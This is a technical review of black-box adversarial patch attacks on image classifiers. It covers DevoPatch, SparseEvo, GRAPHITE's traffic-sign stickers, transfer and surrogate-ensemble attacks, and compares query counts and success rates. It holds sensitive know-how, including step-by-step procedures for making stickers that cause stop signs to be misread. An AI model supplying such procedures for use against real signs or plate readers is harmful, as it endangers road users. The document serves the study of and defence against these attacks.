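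The steps shrink without any schedule as the rectangles in the group grow more alike, until each round moves the edges by only a pixel or two. The published version queries the model on every new rectangle, but it could skip those at least as large as the largest in the group. Such a rectangle will be discarded whatever label the model returns, and the attacker can check its area without a query.

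### How large are the patches?

Chen and colleagues used DevoPatch to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a convolutional network (ResNet-152), a transformer (ViT-B) and the attention-free MLP-Mixer. They allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. For comparison, they ran two score-based attacks, TPA and Patch-RS, using only the label. TPA pastes textures made from target-class photographs. They gave both attacks nearly the same patch area as DevoPatch used on average.

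| Network | Goal | Patch area | DevoPatch | TPA | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | untargeted | 10.0% | 100%, 1,350 | 84.8%, 2,768 | 55.4%, 4,754 |
| ViT-B | untargeted | 13.8% | 100%, 1,314 | 82.3%, 3,109 | 42.1%, 6,152 |
| MLP-Mixer | untargeted | 14.8% | 100%, 1,337 | 96.1%, 1,710 | 63.5%, 3,985 |
| ResNet-152 | targeted | 23.8% | 100%, 1,262 | 82.0%, 12,614 | 0.1%, 49,950 |
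| ViT-B | targeted | 26.0% | 100%, 1,257 | 71.8%, 23,795 | 0.2%, 49,940 |
| MLP-Mixer | targeted | 25.5% | 100%, 1,275 | 91.0%, 8,037 | 0.5%, 49,801 |

Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries. For DevoPatch, the count runs until the patch reaches its smallest size.

Patch-RS almost never reached the target class, even when it could change a quarter of the image. The model rarely assigns random coloured squares to any given class, and without scores the search cannot identify and improve candidates that came close. TPA, also without scores, succeeded far more often because a much larger share of its candidates produce the target class.

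DevoPatch uses larger patches in exchange for fewer queries. Its average targeted patch on ResNet-152 has about 12,000 pixels, 30 times as many as a 20 x 20 patch. Because this size is an average, we can't tell from the 100% success rate how many attacks would have succeeded under a strict limit of, say, 2% of the image area.

More queries help only a little. With mutation steps four times as large, the average untargeted patch shrank from 10.0% to 6.9% of the image and the targeted one from 23.8% to 21.2%, but both searches took more than five times as many queries. Targeted attacks therefore seem to be limited mainly by the pasted material rather than the search. A rectangle from one randomly chosen photograph, fixed in its original position, may need to cover about a fifth of the image to produce the target label. Letting the rectangle move or shrink, as in *Copy and Paste*, might help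 more than further queries.

The photograph is easy to obtain. Pictures from the internet worked about as well as ones from ImageNet. In targeted attacks on ResNet-152, the patch covered an average of 25.6% of the image with internet pictures and 24.1% with ImageNet pictures. Plain white, blue, green, yellow or pink images worked in untargeted attacks, with patch areas of 14% to 15%, but almost never in targeted ones.

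The transformer needed larger patches than the convolutional network, whereas white-box attacks with a single small square gave the opposite result. Chen and colleagues suggest that cutting the image into tiles limits the influence of any one region. Another likely reason is that an ordinary piece of a photograph has not been optimised to attract the transformer's attention.

### Restoring scattered pixels

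An attack on scattered pixels can drop the useless pixels that a rectangle has to keep. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) describes SparseEvo, which uses one yes-or-no entry per pixel to record whether that pixel comes from the target-class photograph or from the victim image. A 224 x 224 image therefore has 50,176 entries. The attacker again doesn't choose any colours, because they all come from the two images.

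SparseEvo also keeps a group of candidates. To make a new one, it keeps a target pixel only if the best candidate and a random mix of two others both have it. It then restores a few more pixels, chosen at random, to their original values and queries the model. In one example, changing 78 pixels, 0.16% of the image, made the model label a traffic light as a "street sign".

Testing pixels individually would take too many queries, so these attacks have to restore many at a time. The best group size shrinks during the search. At first, most target pixels are unnecessary, so the attack can restore hundreds together. Near the end, a large group almost always contains a pixel that the label depends on.

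*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores a group of changed colour values to match the victim image, queries the model, and keeps the restoration only if the label stays the same. The group size is normally 0.2% of the values that still differ from the victim image, though the attack can also use groups twice or half as large. The normal group has 302 values when all 150,528 are still changed, and three when 1,500 are left.

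At least once every 32 queries, a small neural network selects one of seven combinations of group size and restoration rule. One rule restores the smallest colour differences first. Another forms random groups and starts with those that contain the largest differences. The third favours values that belonged to successful restorations earlier in the same attack. The network is trained by reinforcement learning during the attacks, with a reward based on how much it restores, and its training carries over from one image to the next.

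Zhou and colleagues compared RLGPA with SparseEvo and with Pointwise, an older greedy method, on 200 ImageNet images per goal. The table gives the median share of ResNet-50's input that was still changed when the queries ran out:

| Goal | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untargeted | 2,000 | 0.24% | 0.26% | 0.04% |
| untargeted | 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
| targeted | 10,000 | 74.6% | 2.75% | 1.16% |
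| targeted | 20,000 | 65.6% | 0.70% | 0.34% |

With 20,000 queries and a limit of 0.5%, RLGPA's targeted attacks succeeded on 75.5% of images for ResNet-50 and 73.0% for a vision transformer, compared with 29.0% and 15.5% for SparseEvo. RLGPA counts colour values rather than pixels, so its median of 0.34% is about 512 values, which could belong to anywhere from 171 to 512 pixels.

SparseEvo did better than RLGPA at some smaller query budgets. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, SparseEvo changed a median of 2.1% of the image, compared with 8.7% for RLGPA. With 2,000 queries, RLGPA did better, with a median of 0.85% compared with 1.8% for SparseEvo.

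The reinforcement learner seems to contribute little. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the full method left a median of 24.5 changed values out of 3,072. The median was 25.5 when the attack always used the normal group size and 26.5 when it chose the size at random, and neither difference was significant. Always using the third rule with the normal size also gave 25.5. But the median rose to 128 when the attack could not form new groups during the run. Most of the result comes from regrouping the remaining values and remembering which restorations worked, and neither requires a learned planner.

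These figures also give a rough idea of how many more queries an attack needs without scores. Sparse-RS, which uses scores, needed a median of 6,960 queries on ResNet-50 to reach the target class by changing 0.3% of the pixels. RLGPA had only labels and needed 20,000 queries to get about half of its images close to that percentage.

### Restoring everything except the edges

Another approach changes the whole image but protects the parts of the target-class photograph that probably matter most. TEA, by Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, finds the photograph's edges with a standard filter and gives each pixel an edge strength E, usually between 0 and 1. It then repeats the update

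`new value = old value + a * (1 - E) * (victim value - old value)`

where a sets the step size. Smooth areas move quickly towards the victim image, while pixels on strong edges hardly move. When this stops working, TEA applies the same update to small regions chosen at random, and it ends after 25 failures in a row.

Across 1,000 image pairs and four networks, TEA needed an average of 251 queries to cut the distance to the victim image by 60%. The next fastest attack, AHA, needed 845. After 500 queries on ResNet-50, TEA's median distance was 46.8, and the best competing attack's was 64.2. TEA's progress levels off after about 600 queries, so Swaminathan and Akgün then continue from TEA's image with an attack that follows the border between the labels. By 10,000 queries the advantage had disappeared, with a median distance of 8.8 against 8.6 for AHA.

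Their comparison with HopSkipJump is less reliable. They measured a median distance of 79.6 after 20,000 queries on ResNet-50, while Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had reported 10.95 for the same type of network and number of queries. Different test images are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

TEA changes nearly every pixel, so its output can't be used as a patch. A 60% cut is also only a partial restoration, and the outlines of the target object disappear last.

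### Is the model wrong about a pasted object?

If a quarter of a picture shows part of a dog and the rest shows a car, "dog" may be a sensible label. Diehl and colleagues argue that such an image should not count as adversarial. They blame the test as much as the attack, because a classifier that must give one label has to leave out one of the objects. They recommend tests that allow several objects or check several of the top-ranked classes.

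Some of the DevoPatch results support this view, because the network seems to have recognised something that was really in the image. Chen and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a network's prediction, and found that the evidence for the target class lay in the pasted rectangle. Plain colours almost never produced a chosen class, so the content of the photograph was essential.

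By contrast, Brendel and colleagues define an adversarial image by whether it meets the attacker's goal, and state explicitly that the model's answer may make perfect sense to a person. This definition is better suited to security. If a site's filter acts only on the top label, a forbidden picture with a harmless object pasted over a quarter of it may get through with the other three quarters still visible. That is a failure for the site even if the label correctly describes the pasted object.

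There is also reason to think that many of these answers are real mistakes. DevoPatch shrinks the rectangle as long as the model still returns the target label, so the final piece is barely enough to produce that label. When Chen and colleagues showed the finished images to a different network, it gave the target label in only 10% to 20% of cases. If the images plainly showed the target class, the networks should agree more often. Yet patches made by a white-box attack with the same masks transferred in at most 0.2% of cases, so the rectangles contain some content that several networks recognise.

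The same search can begin with a correct answer and end with an obvious error. In one of the Boundary Attack's examples, the first image is a photograph of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people see only a cat, but the network still answers "Dalmatian". The traffic light with 78 changed pixels is a similar case. DevoPatch's large rectangles fall between these extremes, and their area alone isn't enough to tell which are errors, since a small piece might show a whole face and a large one mostly background. It would be fairer to show people the altered images, ask for a single label, and count an error only when most people still choose the victim class.

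## How were 92.2% of traffic-sign pairs attacked with 566 queries each?

DevoPatch pastes part of a target-class photograph onto the victim image and then shrinks it. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same principle to traffic signs. Its lowest-query version succeeded on 92.2% of the 1,806 victim-target pairs of a 43-class model, averaging 566 queries per success. The full version needed 126,000 queries per pair.

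The gap is so large because Feng and colleagues designed GRAPHITE for stickers on real signs. The full version searches for changes that still work from a new viewpoint, in different lighting and with some blur, so it checks every step on 100 altered copies of the image. The low-query version checks each step on one copy. An earlier sticker attack by some of the same researchers needed white-box access and hand-chosen masks, according to the talk abstract *Robust physical perturbation attacks and defenses for deep learning visual classifiers*. GRAPHITE chooses the mask automatically and needs only the classifier's top label.

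### A small mask that survives a change of view

Transform-robustness is the share of random changes of viewpoint, lighting and blur under which an attack still yields the target class. Feng and colleagues generate each change by rotating the sign up to 50 degrees left or right, varying the viewing distance, shifting the crop slightly, blurring the altered area and changing the brightness. They change the brightness with gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power between 1/3.5 and 3.5, so a medium value of 0.5 can fall to 0.09 or rise to 0.82.

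The attack looks for a mask M and content d that solve

`minimise λ * (number of pixels in M) - TR(M, d)`

where TR is the transform-robustness and λ sets how much robustness the attacker will give up to save a pixel. With a weight of 0.005 per pixel, for example, restoring 16 pixels is worthwhile if it costs less than 8 percentage points of robustness.

Choosing the mask is itself a hard problem. Feng and colleagues consider the general problem of deciding whether, under a given scoring rule, a grid has a connected mask of at most r squares with a score of at least t. They argue that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their proof translates set cover, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about masks. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether some k sets from a given list together contain every item.

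The published proof mistakenly assumes that adding squares never lowers a mask's score, which is false for the scoring rule it constructs. A different rule repairs the proof. Each square in the top row of the grid stands for one set. A mask scores 1 if it contains the whole second row and the sets it includes from the top row together contain every item, and 0 otherwise. On a grid n squares wide, a connected mask of at most n + k squares can then score 1 only if k sets are enough to contain every item.

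The theorem covers arbitrary scoring rules, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for real classifiers. An attacker also doesn't need the smallest possible mask, and GRAPHITE finds a reasonably small one by greedily removing pieces.

### How the search works

The attack has five steps:

1. Overlay: paste a picture of the target sign over the whole victim sign.
2. Ranking: take every 4 x 4 block that overlaps the sign, restore the victim's pixels in that block alone, and measure the transform-robustness. Sort the blocks from the least to the most important for the target class.
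3. Binary search: find how many of the least important blocks can go at once while the transform-robustness stays at 85% or more. If even the full overlay falls short of 85%, keep all the blocks.
4. Greedy removal: go through the remaining blocks one at a time. Restore a block if that improves the objective and leaves the transform-robustness at 65% or more.
5. Boosting: keep the mask and change its content to make the attack more robust.

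Feng and colleagues compare the middle steps to cutting holes in a thin overlay until the victim shows through. The finished mask is irregular and may have several separate parts. They chose to restore blocks of pixels because restoring a single pixel would rarely make a measurable difference, while much larger blocks would limit the mask's possible shapes.

Boosting estimates a gradient from random changes. The attack adds a random change u, scaled by β, to the content of the mask and computes

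`g = (TR(M, d + β * u) - TR(M, d)) / β * u`

The attack moves the content in a random direction if that change raises transform-robustness, and in the opposite direction if the change lowers it. Each step combines ten random directions.

GRAPHITE depends on turning labels into a graded score. It submits 100 transformed copies of the same image and counts how many receive the target label. If restoring a block lowers the count from 90 to 84, the block was useful, even though the untransformed image may get the same label either way. Feng and colleagues tested three attacks to check that this score changes gradually. With 1,000 transformations, the change in transform-robustness divided by the size of the random change never exceeded 0.056.

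The drawback is that every measurement takes as many queries as there are transformations. For n transformations and P blocks, the ranking takes n x P queries and the binary search takes n x log P. Greedy removal takes n queries for every block that is still in the list. This is what the steps would cost if 500 blocks overlapped the sign:

| Step | Measurements | Queries with 100 transformations | Queries with 1 transformation |
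|---|---|---|---|
| ranking | 500 | 50,000 | 500 |
| binary search | about 9 | about 900 | about 9 |
| greedy removal | up to 500 | up to 50,000 | up to 500 |
| boosting | depends on budget | up to 20,000 | up to 20,000 |

The boosting budget of 20,000 queries lets the attack change the content about 18 times. Each change requires measuring the current content and ten variations of it, which takes 11 x 100 = 1,100 queries.

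### The three query settings

Feng and colleagues attacked a network trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes of sign. The network classified 97.7% of the test images correctly. They had replaced the benchmark's German stop signs with American ones, and for that class they used a photograph of an American stop sign in their laboratory. For each of the other 42 classes, they used one picture from the internet. The results therefore cover every pair of classes, but only one picture of each class.

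The pictures were 244 x 244 pixels. The attack worked on a 32 x 32 grid and enlarged the result, so each mask pixel covered a square of almost 8 x 8 pixels in the picture. All changes had to stay inside the victim sign.

They ran three versions of the attack on all 1,806 pairs. One version skips the ranking and the binary search, and tries to remove the blocks in random order. The minimum-query version does the same and also uses only one transformation for each measurement. They measured the robustness of every finished attack with 100 transformations, regardless of how many the search had used.

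| Order of blocks | Transformations per measurement | Average transform-robustness | Average mask | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ranked | 100 | 77.8% | 170 pixels (16.6%) | 126,000 |
| random | 100 | 76.4% | 176 pixels (17.2%) | 62,100 |
| random | 1 | 19.9% | 113 pixels (11.0%) | 572 |

Random order halves the number of queries, and using one transformation instead of 100 cuts it by a further factor of about 109. Most of the full attack's queries were therefore needed for physical robustness.

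The ranking used almost 64,000 queries but added only 1.4 percentage points of robustness and made the mask only about 6 pixels smaller. Greedy removal can still work with a poor order because it keeps any block whose removal would do serious damage. Leaving out the transformations had a much larger effect, lowering robustness from 76.4% to 19.9%.

The mask was also about a third smaller when the attack had to work for only one view, so robustness requires a larger mask as well as more queries. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues raised the minimum robustness that greedy removal had to preserve, in steps from 10% to 90%, and both the mask and the number of queries grew.

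With one transformation, the search is much simpler because the measured robustness can only be 0% or 100%. The attack restores a block if the target label survives and keeps the block if it doesn't. Hard-label attacks on scattered pixels follow the same rule. Boosting can then improve little, because the score is already 100% whenever the removal step has succeeded. Boosting can't have used more than a few hundred queries on average, since the total was 572. Most of those queries were probably used on one pass through the blocks.

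An attack can also use an intermediate number of transformations. A measured robustness of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 transformations and about 13 points with 10, so a small sample can easily give the wrong result for a block. Feng and colleagues tried values from 10 to 100 on 90 pairs and found that more transformations generally led to smaller masks and more robust attacks.

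Other ways of using queries were less effective. Repeating the whole process on the first round's result reduced the average mask on those 90 pairs from 172 to 139 pixels, but raised the number of queries from 129,500 to 213,300 and slightly lowered the robustness. Letting the attack change the background as well as the sign helped more. Across all pairs, this raised robustness to 86.7% and shrank the mask to 147 pixels, using 149,000 queries. A digital attacker can always change the background because nothing has to be physically attached to it.

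Making the attack robust to transformations also takes many queries on images other than traffic signs. On 500 random victim-target pairs from CIFAR-10, the full attack used 141,900 queries and reached a transform-robustness of 87.4% with a mask covering 12.3% of the image. Feng and colleagues had to weaken the transformations for this test because the network often failed even on transformed copies of images that hadn't been attacked.

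Against a remote service that answers each query in a tenth of a second and charges Google Cloud's prices, the full attack takes three and a half hours and costs about $188 for one pair, while the minimum-query attack takes less than a minute and is free.

### What counted as a success?

The minimum-query attack counted as successful on a pair if the model returned the target class under at least one of the 100 random transformations. It succeeded on 1,665 of the 1,806 pairs, or 92.2%, with an average of 566 queries and an average mask of 108 pixels, 10.5% of the image. The average of 572 queries in the table includes the 141 failures, which used about 640 queries each and ended with masks of about 173 pixels.

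This is a very lenient standard for a physical attack. On the successful pairs, the target class appeared under an average of 21.6% of the transformations, so a camera's view of the sign would usually not be classified as the target. Feng and colleagues wanted to know whether a minimal number of queries could produce a sign that might cause an accident under the right conditions, so even one failure in 100 views mattered.

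The success rate also depends on the number of transformations in the final test. An attack that works under 1% of all possible transformations has a 1 - 0.99^100 = 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and an almost 100% chance in 1,000 tries. If Feng and colleagues had added more transformations to the test, the same attacks would therefore have had a success rate of at least 92.2%, and probably higher.

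The paper's abstract presents the 92.2% as a result for digital-only attacks, which don't need transform-robustness, but the figure comes from transformed copies. That is the wrong test for a digital attack, because a digital attacker uploads one file and succeeds if the model gives that exact file the target label. An attack that works on the unaltered file could fail under all 100 transformations, and one that fails on the file could still work under a few of them.

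The true digital success rate could therefore be higher or lower than 92.2%. A simple way to find it would be to test the full overlay on all 1,806 pairs, which would take 1,806 queries. If the search used the unaltered image as its only view, it would start from the full overlay and never accept a step that loses the target label, so it would succeed on every pair whose overlay starts with that label. Boosting could only add to these successes. The remaining pairs would mostly be ones where the target sign doesn't fit inside the victim sign, as happens when the victim is a triangle.

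Whenever the overlay works, the attacker has the target label after one query and uses the rest of the 566 to shrink the mask. There was no fixed size limit, so a pair counted as a success however large the final mask was. The masks averaged 113 pixels, with a standard deviation of about 70.

A mask of 10.5% of the image, or 108 pixels, also covers more than 10.5% of the sign, because the sign doesn't fill the picture. When the attack couldn't shrink the mask on a triangular sign, the mask stayed at about 400 to 440 pixels, which must be roughly the sign's area. A 108-pixel mask would cover about a quarter of that.

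The full version of GRAPHITE doesn't succeed on every pair either, even by the lenient standard, although the abstract says it found attacks on all 1,806. Feng and colleagues show individual results for 90 of the pairs, and three of those have a transform-robustness of 0%.

### Is 920,000 queries a fair comparison?

Feng and colleagues first tried to build a hard-label attack from existing parts. They started with OPT-attack, which changes the whole image. It picks a direction in which to change the victim image and uses a binary search to find the distance at which the label becomes the target class. It then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. To limit the changes to a small area, they put OPT-attack inside a loop that removes the least useful pixels and attacks again with the rest.

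The table gives the results on 90 pairs from ten sign classes. The averages for the first three attacks include only the pairs on which they succeeded.

| Attack | Successful pairs | Transform-robustness | Mask, share of image | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-attack with pixel removal | 90 | 1.5% | 24% | 920,000 |
| the same, with transformations | 81 | 80.0% | 59% | 1,959,000 |
| boosting with pixel removal | 81 | 97.9% | 97% | 5,500 |
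| GRAPHITE, full version | all 90 averaged | 75.3% | 17% | 129,500 |

OPT-attack with pixel removal used about 1,600 times as many queries as the minimum-query version of GRAPHITE, and its mask was twice as large. It is the only one of these attacks that Feng and colleagues judged by a digital standard, counting a success when the classifier gave the target label to the attacked image itself, without any transformation.

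OPT-attack is a weak baseline, though, because it tries to make the total change as small as possible, which a patch attacker doesn't need, and the loop repeats this query-heavy search after every round of removal. A fairer digital comparison would test GRAPHITE against another attack that restores pieces of a pasted image and stops at the same mask size. Feng and colleagues also point out that published hard-label attacks need tens or hundreds of thousands of queries, but most of those attacks look for faint changes too.

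Adding transformations to OPT-attack only doubled the number of queries, as the second row of the table shows. But that attack achieved much less, because it hardly moved away from the pasted target sign and left more than half of the image changed. The factor of 109 applies to GRAPHITE's own search, which goes through a similar list of blocks with or without the transformations.

The attack in the third row needed only 5,500 queries because it removed hardly any pixels. Small random changes to the nearly complete target sign soon stopped affecting the robustness, so the estimated gradient was zero and no longer showed which pixels were least useful. Feng and colleagues concluded that a hard-label attack should find the mask before improving the content.

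A white-box version of GRAPHITE, which uses the network's gradients, reached a similar robustness of 77.5% on the same ten classes with a mask about half the size, 8.8% of the image. It ran the attacker's own copy of the network about 40,000 times per pair. A white-box attack with a fixed 64 x 64 square, 6.9% of the image, reached an average robustness of only 10.2%, even though the square was tested at the centre and all four corners. Being able to choose the mask's shape and position seems to matter a great deal when an attack has to keep working as the view changes.

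### What happens outside the file

Feng and colleagues printed two of the full attacks as stickers and put them on a real stop sign. They photographed it from 14 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 45 degrees, outdoors and under two kinds of indoor lighting. With one set of stickers, the model classified the sign as a 30 km/h speed limit in 95.7% of 210 photographs. With the other, it classified the sign as a pedestrian sign, the target class, in 86% to 100% of photographs, depending on the lighting. In videos from an approaching car, the attacks succeeded in 97.5% and 82.1% of the frames checked, respectively. Each attack had taken about 131,000 queries to prepare.

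A third attack, meant to make the classifier read the stop sign as "turn left ahead", had a transform-robustness of 80% on the computer. With real stickers it succeeded in 55.7% of indoor photographs and none of the outdoor ones. Feng and colleagues traced much of the problem to a patch of pure blue, which was hard to print and looked different in sunlight. Gamma correction doesn't change pure blue, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power, so the search had never tested the blue area under different lighting. Transform-robustness predicts physical success only as well as the transformations imitate real conditions. When the researchers darkened the outdoor photographs digitally, the success rate rose from 0% to 52.9%.

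They also attacked OpenALPR, a program that reads licence plates, with stickers on the frame around the plate. This attack was untargeted, so any misreading counted as a success, and it used narrower viewing angles and fewer transformations. It needed an average of 12,950 queries, about a tenth of the number for the traffic signs. With the stickers, OpenALPR misread the first plate in 82.5% of photographs and the second in 67.5%. It misread the second plate in 17.5% of photographs without stickers, so the attack accounts for only part of the 67.5%.

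Attacks designed only for image files succeed much less often when viewed through a camera. In the phone test by Gupta and colleagues, STROKE's success rate fell from 99% to 46%, and IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%.

The conditions were easy, since nobody tilted the phone and any wrong label counted as a success. Neither attack used transformations in its search, so the searches did not favor changes that still work when seen through a camera. STROKE probably lost more because its bars are so thin that a slight blur mixes them with their surroundings.

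Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the phone misclassified photographs of unaltered images. Some of the 46% and 52% may be errors that would have happened without the attacks, in which case the attacks lost even more of their effectiveness than it appears.

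## Can preparation in advance reduce the count to a few queries or none?

GRAPHITE's low-query version starts from scratch on every victim-target pair. An attacker can instead prepare the patch on a substitute model and submit it to the real model once, or use the substitute to shorten a search on the real model. An attacker can also use many queries to find one patch that works on thousands of images.

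### Making the patch on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker downloads a public classifier, uses its gradients to optimise a patch, and submits the finished image to the victim model as the only query. The attack succeeds if the two models respond to the patch in similar ways.

Untargeted attacks transfer better than targeted ones because they need less similarity between the substitute and the victim model. Suppose both models give the correct class a score of 12, the runner-up 8 and "banana" 0. On the substitute, the patch lowers the correct class by 5 points and raises "banana" by 9, so "banana" wins with 9 points against 8 for the runner-up and 7 for the correct class. On the victim model, the patch again lowers the correct class by 5 points but raises "banana" by only 2. The runner-up now wins with 8 points, so the patch works as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted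 one.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) give a similar explanation in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*: an untargeted attack can push a network's features in almost any direction. They cite one method that makes faint changes across the whole image, which transferred in up to 87.9% of untargeted attacks but only about 20% of targeted ones.

For targeted patches, the figures are far lower. Croce and colleagues used gradients to make 50 x 50 patches, 5% of the image, for ten target classes. They tested each patch at random positions on new images:

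| Patch made on | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 94.9% |

If a service runs a public model unchanged, the attacker can prepare the patch on an identical copy and needs no search queries. This preparation is almost useless against a different model.

Whole-image attacks have the same weakness, though newer methods have reduced it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes a targeted method that always succeeded on its own substitute but transferred poorly to other designs, a sign that it had overfitted to the substitute's features. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) instead optimises many small regions of the image towards the target class, so that evidence for that class appears throughout the image. With VGG-16 as the substitute, this raised one basic method's average success rate from 0.2%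 to 10.2%, and a stronger method averaged 49.7% with the same addition. A single small patch can't spread evidence across the image this way.

Gupta and colleagues found that STROKE's untargeted bars transferred moderately well between related convolutional networks, and less well between convolutional networks and transformers. They counted any change in the second model's label as a success, even a change from one wrong label to another.

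*The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a similar pattern for patches along the edges of traffic signs. Patches that fooled one network also fooled another in up to 74.0% of cases, but most transferred poorly to Gtsrb-CNN, which has a dissimilar design. In tests of untargeted patches in *IAP* (2025), the relative size of the two models also affected transfer.

*BB-PATCH* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) reports much more uniform results. A patch trained on ResNet-50 lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 64.1% to 34.2% and MobileNet's from 68.2% to 34.2%. ResNet-50's accuracy under the patch was also 34.2%. Three different networks would rarely fall to the same accuracy, so these figures are weak evidence that patches transfer regardless of design.

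Preparing the patch on a public model can also help when the target was derived from that model. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for robot-control systems derived from public vision-language models, but the patches had almost no effect where further training had substantially changed what the models shared.

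### Using a substitute to choose the position

An attacker can also use a substitute to decide where to put a patch. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) run Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 to find the part of the victim image that matters most for the target class, and place the patch there. A generator network then turns an ordinary small picture into the patch. They train the generator to raise confidence in the target class and to keep the patch similar to the original picture, so that it looks natural.

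These are the success rates on ImageNet with 32 x 32 patches, 2% of the image:

| Victim model | Position from the map | Centre | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 33.4% | 98.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 95.4% | 65.9% | 22.3% |
| Swin-B | 99.3% | 67.8% | 6.7% |

Placing the patch at the map's peak worked better than centring it on every network except ViT-B/32. One possible reason is that ViT-B/32 cuts the image into 32 x 32 pixel tiles. A centred patch covers exactly one tile, while a patch at the map's peak usually overlaps several. A 64 x 64 patch always covers at least one whole tile, and placing one at the map's peak raised the success rate on ViT-B/32 to 99.9%. But the larger patch succeeded only 27.6% of the time when placed at random, so alignment with the tiles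 can't be the whole explanation.

The map also helped on German traffic signs, where 32 x 32 patches placed using the map succeeded in 90% to 97% of cases on three transformers, compared with 1% to 14% for patches placed at random.

The generator is trained using the victim model's confidence in the target class, which normally requires either the model's gradients or a very large number of queries. These success rates therefore don't measure how often a patch would work if submitted once without preparation on the victim model. Kazoom and colleagues call the attack black-box but give no query count, and a full run takes up to 24 hours. They also define success inconsistently, as reaching the target class in one place and as any wrong label in another. The results are better evidence that a position chosen on one network often suits another. An attacker could start a random search like Patch-RS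 from such a position without using any queries to find it.

### Correcting the substitute with a few queries

When a transferred attack fails, the victim model's answers can help correct it. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) does this for untargeted attacks that change the whole image. The attack first follows the substitute's gradient to an image the victim model gets wrong, then uses binary search to move it closer to the original. To shrink the change further, it computes several gradients on the substitute, tests the directions they suggest, and keeps the one that brings the image closest to the original without restoring the correct label. When the substitute stops helping, the attack switches to random steps, as in HopSkipJump.

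The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 under a fixed limit on the total change. Park and colleagues tried two substitutes for each victim model, and the last column shows the better result.

| Victim model | Query budget | Best earlier attack | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 8.5% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 250 | 10.5% | 52.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 60.5% | 82.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 100 | 26.8% | 72.0% |
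| MobileNet-V2 | 250 | 32.0% | 83.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 1,000 | 85.6% | 97.6% |

Park and colleagues describe the improvement at 100 and 250 queries as about fivefold. That matches the results on ResNet-18, but on MobileNet-V2 the success rate rose by a factor of about 2.7. With 1,000 queries, the advantage was much smaller on both models. The success rate also depended on the substitute model. On ResNet-18 with 100 queries, it was 38.4% with MobileNet-V2 as the substitute and 28.1% with GoogLeNet.

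Cai and colleagues reduced the count much further by using 20 substitutes. Each has a weight w and a loss L, which is low when the image fools that substitute. For any set of weights, the attacker can use gradients to find the image that minimises

`w_1 * L_1 + w_2 * L_2 + ... + w_20 * L_20`

The attack then searches for good weights:

1. Give all substitutes equal weight, make the image and submit it.
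2. If it fails, pick one substitute and make two new images, one with its weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower.
3. Submit both and keep the weights that bring the victim model closer to the target class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with another substitute until the attack succeeds or has used 50 queries.

The search chooses only 20 numbers, and almost every candidate already fools many networks. Targeted attacks succeeded on 95.9% of images for VGG-19, using 3.0 queries on average. On DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, they succeeded on more than 99%, using an average of 1.8. Untargeted attacks needed 1.2 queries on average and almost never failed. Two earlier methods that also used substitutes needed 70 to 101 queries for targeted attacks.

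The average of 3.0 queries seems to cover only successful attacks. Counting each failure on VGG-19 as 50 queries raises the average to about 4.9, which is still very low. Most of the computation happens on the attacker's computer, where making one image with 20 substitute models took about 18 seconds.

The method can also work when the victim model returns only a label. Cai and colleagues attacked their own copy of VGG-19, saved every image the search produced, and submitted these images to another model in the same order until one worked. This succeeded for nearly every original image on five of six models. The sixth was ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, and only one of the 20 substitute models was a transformer. Against ViT-L/16, the first image worked 18% of the time, and at least one image in the series worked 63% of the time.

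*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports a similar gap for attacks prepared on four substitutes and submitted without any search. These attacks succeeded on about 78% of images for two convolutional networks and on 30% to 34% for two transformers.

Most of these substitutes and victim models learned the same classes from the same ImageNet photographs. A commercial service is a harder test because its training data and list of labels are unknown. Cai and colleagues changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries. But the service's labels are broad and can overlap, so a new top label isn't always wrong.

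### Does this work for patches?

The attacks by Park et al. and Cai et al. make faint changes to the whole image, so their query counts do not apply to patches. The closest patch equivalent is *IAP*, which uses a ResNet-50 substitute to choose the patch's position and prepare its content in 400 gradient steps. It then refines the patch in 200 steps on the victim model, estimating the gradient from the model's scores.

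A prepared starting point doesn't guarantee a short search. IAP achieves high untargeted success rates on several models from such a start, but it takes up to 12,000 queries, at 60 per step. Patch-RS needed a median of about 430 queries without a substitute model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 12,000 is a maximum and IAP also tries to make its patch hard to see.

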